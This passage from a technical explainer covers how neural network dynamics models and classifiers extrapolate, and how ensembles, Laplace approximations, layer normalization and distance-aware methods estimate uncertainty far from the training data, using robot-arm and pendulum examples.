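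The network learns the two limits during training, and a small penalty keeps them close to the lowest and highest variances it predicts on the training data. Chua and colleagues report that this helped significantly. The limits prevent absurd values, but they do not make the variance indicate how far an input is from the training data. If the standard deviations on the training data lie between 0.01 and 0.1 newtons, the network predicts a standard deviation of at most about 0.1 newtons for the fast swing, where its error is 7.84 newtons. In a direction where the log-variance slopes downward, it predicts about 0.01 newtons.

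### Disagreement within an ensemble

The members of an ensemble can differ in slope, so their predictions can move apart with distance. Along a ray, once every member has reached its last region, member i predicts m_i t + c_i at distance t. The variance of the predictions across members is

t² Var(m) + 2t Cov(m, c) + Var(c)

For large t the first term dominates, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, at a rate equal to the standard deviation of the slopes. If all the slopes are the same, the disagreement stays constant.

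The error grows at a different rate. Suppose a joint's response x equals the command up to 1 and then stays at 1 because the motor has reached its limit. The training commands all lie between 0 and 1, and three networks fit the data almost perfectly, with slopes of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01.

| Command x | True response | Mean prediction | Error | Standard deviation across members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
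| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

At x = 10 the error is 90 times the standard deviation. The interval within two standard deviations of the mean runs from 9.8 to 10.2, but the true response is 1. As x increases further, the ratio of error to standard deviation rises toward 100.

The disagreement can still help detect commands outside the training range. An engineer who rejects every prediction with a standard deviation above 0.015 would accept all the training commands and reject commands above 1.5. This works here because the members agree closely on the training data. If noise made them differ by 0.1 there, the threshold would have to be higher, and the differences in slope would not be noticeable until about x = 10.

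More data of the same kind can make the uncertainty estimate worse. The recordings near the edge largely determine each member's slope there. Four times as many recordings between 0 and 1 would halve the differences in slope caused by measurement noise, as they would for a fitted straight line. If noise caused all the differences, the members would then disagree half as much at x = 10, but their error would still be 9. Disagreement measures how precisely the data determine the slope at the edge, but that slope contains no information about the motor's limit.

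Evidence is mixed on whether ensembles become uncertain far from their training data. Chua and colleagues fitted an ensemble of two networks to 2,000 points of a noisy sine wave with a gap in the middle, and the members agreed near the data but tended to disagree far from it. Rocha and colleagues report that ensembles were confidently wrong about distant points of a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Both are small artificial problems, and neither shows how often the members of an ensemble used as a robot's dynamics model share a wrong slope. Ensembles of networks that output variances remain in use, and Frauenknecht and colleagues describe them as a particularly successful kind of dynamics model.

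### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Image and text models often behave quite differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that their predictions tend to approach a fixed value as the inputs become less familiar. The value is close to the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction for a network that has to ignore its input:

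f* = the constant f with the smallest average loss L(f, y_i) over the training labels y_i

For squared loss, f* is the average label. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. For a network that outputs a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels.

The study covered eight datasets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier separated the two, the closer the original network's predictions were to f*. Networks with a variance output predicted a larger variance on less familiar images, whereas Chua and colleagues sometimes saw the variance collapse.

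On training inputs, the outputs of one layer mostly lie in the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond strongly. Hidden outputs for unfamiliar inputs align less with these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. The final prediction then depends mostly on the constants added in each layer, and in the trained networks these constants alone gave a prediction close to f*.

The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to mislead the classifier, the hidden signals became larger and the predictions moved away from f*. In a network that estimated ages from photographs, the predictions drifted towards f* when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they were speckled with noise. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled photographs, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it responded to the uneven texture as if it were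 wrinkles. They write that they cannot yet say when the drift is reliable.

These findings do not contradict linear extrapolation, which describes how the output changes as an input is scaled up. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an unfamiliar image differs from the training images in its pattern rather than its magnitude. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues likewise assumes inputs of bounded norm. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. An unfamiliar pattern may produce an output near zero, but unless the output is exactly zero, it grows in proportion as the pattern is scaled up.

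How the robot arm's model extrapolates therefore depends on its input. If the model receives speeds and torques as numbers, a faster swing gives it larger numbers, and its predictions should extrapolate linearly. If it receives camera images of an unfamiliar workshop, its predictions are more likely to move towards the average outcome in its recordings. Rocha and colleagues consider the second case more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than a value that is visibly diverging.

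Falling back to the average can be useful if the average leads to a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for naming the class of a CIFAR-10 image: 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for declining, so declining is the better choice. As they added noise to the images, the system declined more often, even though its training data contained no noisy images. A dynamics model that falls back to the average change in uneventful robot recordings lacks this protection, because it predicts that unfamiliar actions will be uneventful too.

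### Smooth activation functions

Many newer networks use a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. One smooth function, the sigmoid, levels off in both directions, so a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units has a bounded output. Rocha and colleagues trained such a network on x² between −3 and 3, where x² is at most 9. Outside this range, the network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while x² keeps rising.

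The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. A GELU network can still grow without bound in both directions, because its hidden units can have input weights of either sign. In a network with 64 hidden units trained on x², 34 units had a positive input weight and grew to the right, while 30 had a negative one and grew to the left. The output had a slope of 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left. At a distance of 200 from zero, the network predicted about 1,100 on one side and 1,180 on the other, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with different widths and starting points, 14 grew without bound on both sides.

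The swish function, also called SiLU, has a similar shape to ReLU. Chua and colleagues used it in their dynamics models, so those models are not piecewise linear, but they approach straight lines far from the data. The formulas for the variance output and the ensemble therefore hold approximately there.

Extrapolation improves when the network contains a nonlinearity that suits the target function. In tests by Xu and colleagues, networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh function if the training range was wide enough. Networks with squared units extrapolated quadratics with two layers but not with four, because extra layers produce higher powers. An engineer who knows the physics can also transform the inputs. The force in the pendulum rod is quadratic in v but linear in v², so a ReLU network that receives v² could extrapolate it. The network would still have to learn the slope accurately,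 because a 10% error in the slope causes a force error of 0.9 newtons at 3 metres per second.

### Layer normalization

For each input, layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of a layer's values z_j and divides by their standard deviation σ:

z̃_j = (z_j − μ)/σ

Far along a ray, the values entering the normalization grow in proportion to the distance, and the normalization cancels this growth. For example, it maps both (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) to (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). The output therefore approaches a fixed value on each ray instead of following a straight line.

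Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalization, there are training sets for which the average prediction over random starting weights grows without limit. With a single normalization anywhere in the network, the average prediction stays bounded for every training set. The theorem treats such a network as a kernel method, for which a standard argument gives the bound

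|average prediction at x| ≤ max|y| · √(Cn/λ)

Here n is the number of training examples, max|y| is the largest absolute value of a training target, C is the largest value of the kernel k(x, x), and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs. The bound printed in the paper has the square root of max|y| in place of max|y|. That cannot be right in general, because multiplying all targets by four multiplies the predictions by four but the printed bound only by two. In both versions, the bound can be far above any value in the data, because λ is small when two training inputs nearly coincide.

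The guarantee also depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalization, some of the weight settings that fit a training set equally well give arbitrarily large outputs. If all of a finite network's signals pass through a normalization, its outputs are bounded, but no single bound holds for all such networks.

In experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, small ReLU networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with normalization quickly levelled off. A test on proteins suggests that levelling off can help. The networks learned to predict a structural measure from nine features of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and then made predictions for larger proteins. Both kinds of network were almost equally accurate on the small proteins, but on the larger ones the R² was 0.50 with normalization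 and 0.31 without. Levelling off gave wrong predictions when the true relationship was a straight line, and the researchers do not claim that normalization solves extrapolation.

Transformers, one of the main families of world models in the survey by Zidan and colleagues, usually contain normalization layers and GELU or similar units. Their outputs stay bounded if a normalization layer follows the last skip connection, a path that carries values past a layer unchanged. If such a model adds its output to the current state, the change it predicts per step is also bounded.

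When predictions are bounded, the log-variance approaches a fixed value along each ray, so it can no longer rise or fall without limit, but that value is not guaranteed to be high. The predictions of ensemble members also approach fixed values, so their disagreement stops growing. If three members level off at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 newtons as swings get faster, their standard deviation stays at 0.1 newtons while the true force rises with the square of the speed.

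## Laplace approximations and the growth of variance with distance

Unlike a deep ensemble, a Laplace approximation needs only one training run to produce a distribution of networks. It measures how far the weights can move before the network fits its training data noticeably worse. The uncertainty about a logit then grows with distance from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that this growth keeps the confidence of a two-class ReLU network below 100% as the distance goes to infinity. The limit can still be 99.99999%, so the size of the uncertainty matters as well as its growth.

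### From trained weights to a distribution over weights

Ordinary training looks for weights that give the training labels a high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty amounts to a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ₀². The trained weights θ* are then the most probable weights given the data. The Laplace approximation works as follows:

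1. Train the network as usual to obtain θ*.
2. Compute the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (without the penalty) at θ*. It describes how sharply the loss curves upward when the weights move.
3. Add the curvature of the prior and invert the result to get a covariance matrix, Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹.
4. For a new input, average the predicted probabilities over weights drawn from a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance Σ.

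The inversion works because the loss is roughly a parabola near its minimum, so the exponential of the negative loss is roughly a Gaussian there. The steeper the parabola, the narrower the Gaussian.

Suppose a two-class classifier has one input x, one weight w and the logit wx, and the trained weight is 1. A training example at x adds p(1 − p)x² to H, where p is the predicted probability. At x = 2, the probability is 88% and the contribution is 0.42. Five such examples give H = 2.1, so with σ₀² = 1 the variance of the weight is 1/(2.1 + 1) = 0.32. Five hundred examples give H = 210 and a variance of 0.005.

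### All layers or only the last

The full Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Laplace approximations over all layers therefore simplify it. A diagonal version gives each weight its own variance and ignores correlations. A Kronecker-factored version describes each layer's covariance with two much smaller matrices.

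The last-layer version treats everything before the final layer as a fixed function φ(x), the features, and puts a Gaussian only on the final weights. In ResNet-152, a large image network, φ(x) has 2,048 entries, so a two-class problem needs one inversion of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. With K classes the matrix is K times as wide, and Kronecker factors again reduce the work. Kristiadi and colleagues measured these times, in seconds, for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network:

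| Method | Fitting the Gaussian | Predicting the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 1.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 23.0 | 1.7 |
| All layers, diagonal | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| All layers, Kronecker-factored | 78.1 | 151.0 |

The all-layer versions are slow at prediction because they sample 20 complete networks and run every image through each one. A planner that evaluates thousands of rollouts per plan would repeat this computation in every rollout.

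### Why confidence levels off below 100%

A two-class network needs only one logit f, and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−f)). In the last-layer version f = w · φ(x). Since w is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit is Gaussian too, with mean m(x) = μ · φ(x) and variance

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

In the all-layer version, a linear approximation of the network around θ* gives the same form, with the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights in place of φ(x).

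The average of 1/(1 + exp(−f)) over this Gaussian has no exact formula. A standard approximation replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative distribution of a Gaussian, which has almost the same shape. The averaged probability is then about 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with

z(x) = m(x) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x))

The trained network's logit is divided by a number that grows with the variance. Because that number is positive, z has the same sign as m, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

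Now scale an input x by a growing factor α. Once the ray has reached its outer region, the features are linear in α, so φ(αx) = αu + c for fixed vectors u and c. The mean logit grows like α and the variance like α². The square root of the variance therefore also grows like α, and the two cancel:

|z(αx)| → |μ · u| / √((π/8) uᵀΣu)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖u‖. The denominator is at least √((π/8)λ_min) ‖u‖, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The limit of |z| is therefore at most ‖μ‖/√((π/8)λ_min). This bound is finite, so the confidence tends to a value below 100%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for the all-layer version.

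In the one-weight example, the limit of z is 1/√((π/8) × the variance of the weight).

| Input x | Confidence, ordinary network | Weight variance 0.5 | Weight variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 71.4% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 90.0% | 99.98% |
| 100 | over 99.99999% | 90.5% | 99.99999% |
| Limit | 100% | 90.5% | 99.99999% |

The theorem covers both of the last two columns, but only a variance of 0.5 gives a useful warning. Each draw of the weight gives an ordinary classifier that becomes certain of one class or the other far from the data, so the averaged confidence there is the share of draws that agree with the majority. With a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, about 92% of draws are positive (the formula's 90.5% is an approximation). With a variance of 0.01, a weight would have to fall more than ten standard deviations below the mean to be negative, so practically all draws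 agree.

The theorem also holds for any Gaussian over the weights, whether or not it comes from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues tried one with the same variance for every weight, tuned by cross-validation. Confidence far from the data again levelled off below 100%, but confidence near the data no longer followed the pattern of the training points, because the variances did not depend on the curvature of the loss.

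### The prior variance

The prior variance σ₀² is the main control over the limit. If λ_i is an eigenvalue of H, the corresponding eigenvalue of Σ is

σ₀² / (1 + σ₀²λ_i)

If the data do not constrain a combination of weights at all, λ_i is zero and the variance equals σ₀². If they do constrain it, the variance cannot exceed 1/λ_i, however large the prior variance. The next table shows the effect for five training examples at x = 2, with the trained weight held at 1.

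| Prior variance | Weight variance | Confidence at x = 2 | Limit far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 86.8% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 83.6% | 94.3% |
| Infinite | 0.48 | 81.9% | 91.0% |

A larger prior variance lowers confidence far away, but also lowers it at the training inputs. With five hundred examples instead of five, the limiting confidence stays above 99.99999% even for an infinite prior variance. More data at x = 2 therefore make the classifier more certain about x = 1,000. This is justified if the logit is proportional to x everywhere, but the data at x = 2 do not show whether it is.

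Kristiadi and colleagues also give a bound on the confidence for an infinite prior variance, but it mistakenly multiplies by the largest eigenvalue of H where the argument in their proof requires dividing by it. With five hundred examples, the printed bound would put the limit at no more than 53%. Their qualitative conclusion, that confidence falls as the prior variance rises, does not depend on this bound.

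In a large network, the data barely constrain many combinations of weights, so the prior variance has more influence. This is partly because an example that the network already classifies with near certainty has a p(1 − p) close to zero and adds little curvature. To choose the prior variance, Kristiadi and colleagues searched for a value that gives high probability to the correct classes of validation images and spreads probability evenly across the classes for images of random noise. They point out that validation images alone are not enough to choose the value, because these images lie close to the training data. The method therefore also relies on unfamiliar inputs, although it uses them to fit only one number.

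### Results on images

To test the theorem, Kristiadi and colleagues built two-class problems from the pairs of classes that were hardest to tell apart, and multiplied noise images by 100 to place them far from the data. The table gives average confidences, which cannot fall below 50% with two classes.

| Source of the two classes | Test images, ordinary | Far noise, ordinary | Test images, last-layer Laplace | Far noise, last-layer Laplace |
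|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% |

Confidence on the far noise now gets close to the minimum, but confidence on the test images also drops by about 19 to 28 percentage points.

The proof covers only two classes, so performance on the complete datasets has to be tested experimentally. With noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but on MNIST it remained at 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the eigenvalues of the covariance were too small on MNIST, possibly because of the architecture and the training procedure. This would match the one-weight example with a variance of 0.01. The Kronecker-factored version, which treats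 more layers as uncertain, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6% but did worse than the last-layer version on the other datasets, with 61.8% for CIFAR-10.

The gains were smaller on realistic unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace lowered average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it also lowered confidence on familiar images from 97.1% to 92.8%. The probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

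Some of the confidence lost on familiar images had been unjustified. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 13.1 to 3.6 percentage points. Temperature scaling also reduced the error to 3.6 points, but the network's confidence on noise far from the training data was still 98.4%.

### Infinitely many ReLU features

Confidence falls all the way to equal probabilities only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance. With a finite set of ReLU features, the variance grows only as the square, because each output grows linearly once all the relevant units have switched on. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) adds infinitely many features, so that new ones keep switching on as the input moves away.

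For a single input x, their construction starts with K features max(0, x − c_i). The switching points c_i lie at equal intervals between 0 and some large value C. Each feature gets an independent random weight with mean zero and variance σ²C/K. The variance of the weighted sum is then

σ² (C/K) Σ_i max(0, x − c_i)²

As K grows, this sum turns into an integral. For x between 0 and C, the variance becomes

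k(x, x) = σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

The number of active features grows in proportion to x and the typical square of each grows like x², so the variance grows like x³. The result doesn't depend on the upper end C, so C can be arbitrarily large. The covariance between the values at two inputs x and x' follows from the same integral, with (x − c)(x' − c) in place of the square and the smaller of the two inputs as the upper limit. This function is called the cubic spline kernel, and it defines a Gaussian process. A mirror image of the kernel covers negative inputs. When inputs have several dimensions, the kernel is the average of the one-dimensional kernels, so an unusual value in one dimension is enough to raise the variance.

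The new variance is zero at the origin and tiny close to it. If the training data lie there after centring and scaling, they carry almost no information about the added features. Kristiadi and colleagues can therefore skip the expensive step of fitting the Gaussian process to the data. They add it to a trained network at prediction time:

1. Compute the added variance k(x, x) for the new input.
2. Draw a set of weights from the Laplace Gaussian and compute the logits.
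3. Add to each logit an independent random number with mean zero and variance k(x, x).
4. Apply the softmax, and average the probabilities over many draws.

Since the added numbers have mean zero, the mean logits do not change. The extra computation is one pass through the trained network and a few kernel evaluations.

In the formula for z, the numerator still grows like α, but the denominator now grows like α^1.5, so the ratio shrinks like 1/√α and tends to zero. With more than two classes, a similar approximation divides each logit by its own growing factor. The rescaled logits all tend to zero, and the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. Unlike the earlier theorem, this one covers any number of classes, and its limit does not depend on the covariance of the weights.

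Confidence can fall slowly with distance from the data. In the one-weight example with a weight variance of 0.01, adding the kernel with σ² = 0.01 gives a confidence of 99.8% at x = 10, 94% at x = 100, 71% at x = 1,000 and 57% at x = 10,000. A larger σ² makes confidence fall faster but adds more variance near the data. To lower confidence sooner, Kristiadi and colleagues also place infinitely many features on the outputs of the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training images than it does in pixel space.

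They tested behaviour far from the training data with noise images multiplied by 2,000. For a Kronecker-factored Laplace network, the added features lowered the average confidence from 64.5% to 29.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% for SVHN. The lowered figures are still well above the ideal of 10% for ten classes, but each average used only ten draws. If every draw were certain of a class picked at random from the ten, the most common class would receive 27.5% of the votes on average, so the SVHN result is what complete uncertainty would produce in this test.

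For images within the normal pixel range, the next table gives the share of unfamiliar images that are accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five unfamiliar sets. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned σ² on validation images, either alone or together with noise.

| Training data | Ordinary network | Deep ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | With added features, tuned on validation images | With added features, tuned on noise too |
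|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

The large improvement on MNIST comes from images that look nothing like digits. With tuning on validation images, the share of noise images that passed fell from 99.7% to zero, and the share of clothing images fell from 19.1% to 1.3%. For handwritten letters, which resemble digits, the share fell only from 23.3% to 21.9%.

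Tuning on noise as well as validation images improves detection but worsens calibration. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error was 2.8 percentage points with last-layer Laplace, 3.6 with features tuned on validation images only, and 12.5 with features tuned on both. In the last case, confidence on familiar images averaged 85.9%, while accuracy was 94.3%. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to each layer's kernel having a single multiplier, which cannot make the variance high on unfamiliar images and low on training images very close to them.

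### Error bars for predicted quantities

In a dynamics model, the variance of the output is itself the epistemic uncertainty. If the loss is the squared error and the features are fixed, the loss is exactly a parabola in the last-layer weights, and a Gaussian prior makes the resulting Gaussian exact as well. With a known noise variance s², the variance of an observed outcome is

s² + φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

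The second term grows quadratically in an outer region whenever the features keep growing, so the epistemic standard deviation grows linearly. This keeps the variance from collapsing far from the data, as it can in networks that output their own variance.

Linear growth of the standard deviation is the right order if the true function has a bounded slope. Suppose the true slope never exceeds L in size and the network extrapolates with slope m. Moving a distance d then adds at most (L + |m|)d to the error, so the ratio of the error to the standard deviation stays bounded, although the bound can be large.

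For example, suppose the training data for the motor that reaches its limit at a command of 1 consist of 300 commands spread evenly between 0 and 1, with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1. The squared commands add up to about 100, so the estimated slope has a variance of 0.01/100 and a standard deviation of 0.01. At a command of 10, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.1 and the error is 9, the same as for the ensemble of three networks. The pendulum's force error grows with the square of the speed, so a standard deviation that grows linearly becomes a smaller fraction of the error as the speed increases.

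When variance grows with the cube of distance, the standard deviation grows as distance to the power 1.5, so it eventually exceeds the error for any function with bounded slope. In the motor example with σ² = 0.001, this happens at a command of about 3,000. The standard deviation does not stay above an error that grows quadratically.

In a test on small regression datasets, Kristiadi and colleagues compared error bars (standard deviations) on ordinary inputs with those on random inputs multiplied by 2,000. On house-price data, last-layer Laplace gave average error bars of 0.41 near the data and 823 far away, and the added features raised the far value to 2,504. On wine data, they raised the far value from 24 to 1,949. Error bars near the data hardly changed on either dataset. They had set σ² to 0.001, and the formula σ²x³/3 alone implies error bars of roughly 2,000 at such distant inputs,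 regardless of the dataset. The test confirms that the variance grows as intended, but it cannot show whether the error bars are the right size, because nobody knows the true values at those inputs.

### Variational last layers and the limits of one Gaussian

The closest relative of last-layer Laplace is the variational Bayesian last layer, which Harrison and colleagues introduced in 2024. It learns the Gaussian's mean and covariance along with the rest of the network, whereas Laplace fits its Gaussian after training. Variational methods choose the Gaussian whose draws make the training data probable on average, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this variant then computes its predictive distribution from a formula in a single pass, without sampling. Its output variance has the same form φᵀΣφ, so with ReLU features it also grows at most quadratically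 with distance. Training the covariance can change the size of the variance but not this rate.

These two methods put a single Gaussian around one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that large networks have many separate solutions that fit the data about equally well, with regions of high loss between them. A Gaussian around one solution misses its disagreement with the others, and they say this is why approximate Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks. Combining Gaussians around several separately trained networks recovers much of the difference, but requires as many training runs as an ensemble. The newest Laplace method in the timeline of their 2026 survey dates from 2021. They list hybrid designs and greater diversity in last layers among the open problems.

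They also object that last-layer methods treat the features as certain. In the gripper classifier, the only hidden unit is off below 1 metre per second, so φ(x) is zero there and a Gaussian on the unit's output weight adds no variance at any backward speed. With layer normalization before the last layer, the features approach a fixed value along each ray, so the variance stops growing. SNGP, the spectral-normalized Gaussian process, also uses a Laplace approximation to compute its covariance, but it constrains the features to preserve distances between inputs. Without such a constraint, φ can map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, and the two inputs then have the same variance whatever Σ is.

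## What distance awareness means and why it is thought necessary

The definition of distance awareness comes from the two papers that introduced SNGP: Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. A model is distance aware if some summary u(x) of its prediction, such as the variance or the entropy, satisfies

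u(x) = v(d(x))

where d(x) is the average distance from x to the training inputs and v is a monotonic function, which in practice means an increasing one. The 2022 paper averages the distance itself, and the 2020 paper averages its square. Both papers require a suitable metric, one in which distance reflects meaningful differences. For sentences, they suggest similarity of meaning. Their standard example of a distance-aware model is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel.

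### Distance from the decision boundary

As the one-dimensional ReLU example showed, an ordinary classifier's confidence reflects distance from the decision boundary instead. With two classes and features h(x), the difference between the logits is f = w · h(x) + b, and the features lie at a distance |f|/‖w‖ from the boundary, where f = 0. The confidence is therefore

1 / (1 + exp(−‖w‖ × distance from the boundary))

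If ‖w‖ = 2, an input 5 units from the boundary gets a confidence of 99.995%, whether it has a thousand training examples near it or none. An input on the boundary gets 50%, even in the middle of dense data. Moving the features any distance parallel to the boundary leaves the confidence unchanged.

Liu and colleagues regard both distances as reasonable measures of uncertainty. Distance from the boundary is suited to finding ambiguous test inputs when they come from the same distribution as the training data. Distance from the data is suited to safety-critical uses in which the inputs are likely to change. A model can also combine the two, as in the Laplace formula z = m/√(1 + (π/8)v), where the mean logit m reflects distance from the boundary and the variance v can reflect distance from the data.

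### The minimax argument

The argument that distance awareness is necessary treats prediction as a game. The classifier states a probability for each class, an opponent called nature chooses the true probabilities, and the classifier receives a penalty. The penalty must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Examples are the log loss, −log p_y for the true class y, and the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome. Calibration error would not work as the penalty, because a predictor that ignores its input and always states the overall class frequencies has a calibration error of zero.

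The argument has five steps:

1. The training data come from one part of the input space, the training domain. The model learns the class probabilities inside it and knows nothing about them outside.
2. Outside the domain, nature may choose any class probabilities, including the worst ones for the classifier.
3. The prediction with the smallest worst-case penalty there is the uniform one, 1/K for each of K classes.
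4. The best predictor therefore uses what it has learned inside the domain and the uniform prediction outside, so it needs the probability that an input lies inside.
5. To estimate that probability, it needs a measure of the input's distance from the training data.

The third step is easy to check for the log loss. In the worst case, the true class is the one with the lowest predicted probability. With K classes, that probability cannot exceed 1/K, so the worst-case loss is at least log K, and only the uniform prediction achieves this. With two classes, a 90/10 prediction has a worst-case log loss of 2.30, compared with 0.69 for a 50/50 prediction. The worst-case Brier scores are 1.62 and 0.5. Liu and colleagues state the result for a broad family of scoring rules that includes both.

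### Objections to the argument

Engineers often know something about inputs outside the training domain. For example, a model that uses the formula for the force in the pendulum rod can estimate the mass from slow recordings and predict the force in a fast swing. Liu and colleagues answer that nothing guarantees that the regions inside and outside the training domain are similar, and that relying on such similarity can lead to arbitrarily bad predictions. This is a fair reply for a network that has only its data, but their conclusion then applies only to predictors of that kind.

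If we assume complete ignorance outside the domain, there is also no reason for uncertainty to rise gradually. The prediction would be the same uniform one for an input just beyond the boundary as for one a thousand times further out. A gradual rise makes sense if the unknown function changes gradually, as an RBF kernel assumes, but the minimax argument excludes that assumption. Distance could still help to judge whether an input belongs to the domain, because a finite sample does not show exactly where the domain ends.

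Treating nature as an opponent is deliberately pessimistic. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that the uniform prediction is conservative, since it assumes that the true class is always as far as possible from the predicted one and that all classes differ in meaning. These assumptions might hold for a cancer model if an unfamiliar case turned out to be a type that needs entirely different treatment, but they don't hold when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a photograph of a pickup truck, because "truck" is a sensible answer. Liu and colleagues accept that a non-uniform prediction is reasonable in such cases and leave them out of their analysis.

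The uniform prediction can also be worse on average. Suppose the gripper held its part in 90% of the recordings and does so equally often in unfamiliar situations. Predicting 90% then gives an average log loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50%. The kernel density network of Dey and colleagues, which falls back to the class frequencies, would do better here. The uniform prediction is preferable only if the worst case matters more than the average.

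The formula for the best predictor needs care as well. If q is the probability that the input lies inside the domain, it reads

p(y | x) = q · p_inside(y | x) + (1 − q)/K

The proof handles the two regions separately, so it covers only inputs for which q is 0 or 1. The formula is not worst-case optimal when q is between 0 and 1. Suppose the learned prediction is 90% "holds" and q is 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. In the worst case, though, every outside case is a "slips", and the best prediction is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, under both the log loss and the Brier score. This prediction also depends on q, so the predictor still needs it.

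The final step, from membership to distance, has no proof. Liu and colleagues introduce it with the words "it stands to reason", and their formal proposition takes the domain probability as given. An engineer could test membership without measuring distance, for instance with a rule that the recordings cover speeds up to 0.2 metres per second. One could call this rule a distance by setting the distance to 0 for two speeds on the same side of the limit and to 1 otherwise. The claim that a predictor needs a distance is therefore informative only if the metric is chosen in advance, because otherwise every rule would count as a distance.

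Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that distance awareness is necessary for a good predictor, not that it is sufficient. The one-weight Laplace classifier with a weight variance of 0.01 is a counterexample to sufficiency. If its training inputs have mean zero and variance s², the average squared distance from x to them is x² + s². The variance of its logit is 0.01x², which increases linearly with that distance, so the classifier meets the 2020 definition if the logit's variance counts as the summary, as it does in the Gaussian process example. Yet its confidence at x = 100 is 99.99999%.

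### What replaces the uniform prediction in regression

A dynamics model predicts real-valued quantities, and there is no uniform distribution over all real numbers. The minimax problem has no solution either. For a Gaussian prediction, the log loss contains the squared error divided by the variance, so a sufficiently extreme outcome can make it arbitrarily large. The same holds for any other distribution, because its density must come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere on an infinite line, and the log loss grows without limit as the density approaches zero. A worst-case answer therefore requires some limit on the outcomes.

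Physics may supply one. If the hand's next speed must lie between 0 and 4 metres per second, a uniform distribution over that range has the smallest worst-case log loss. But the distribution depends on which quantity is chosen. A uniform distribution over speed gives a 50% probability of exceeding 2 metres per second, while one over the square of the speed, which determines the kinetic energy, gives 75%.

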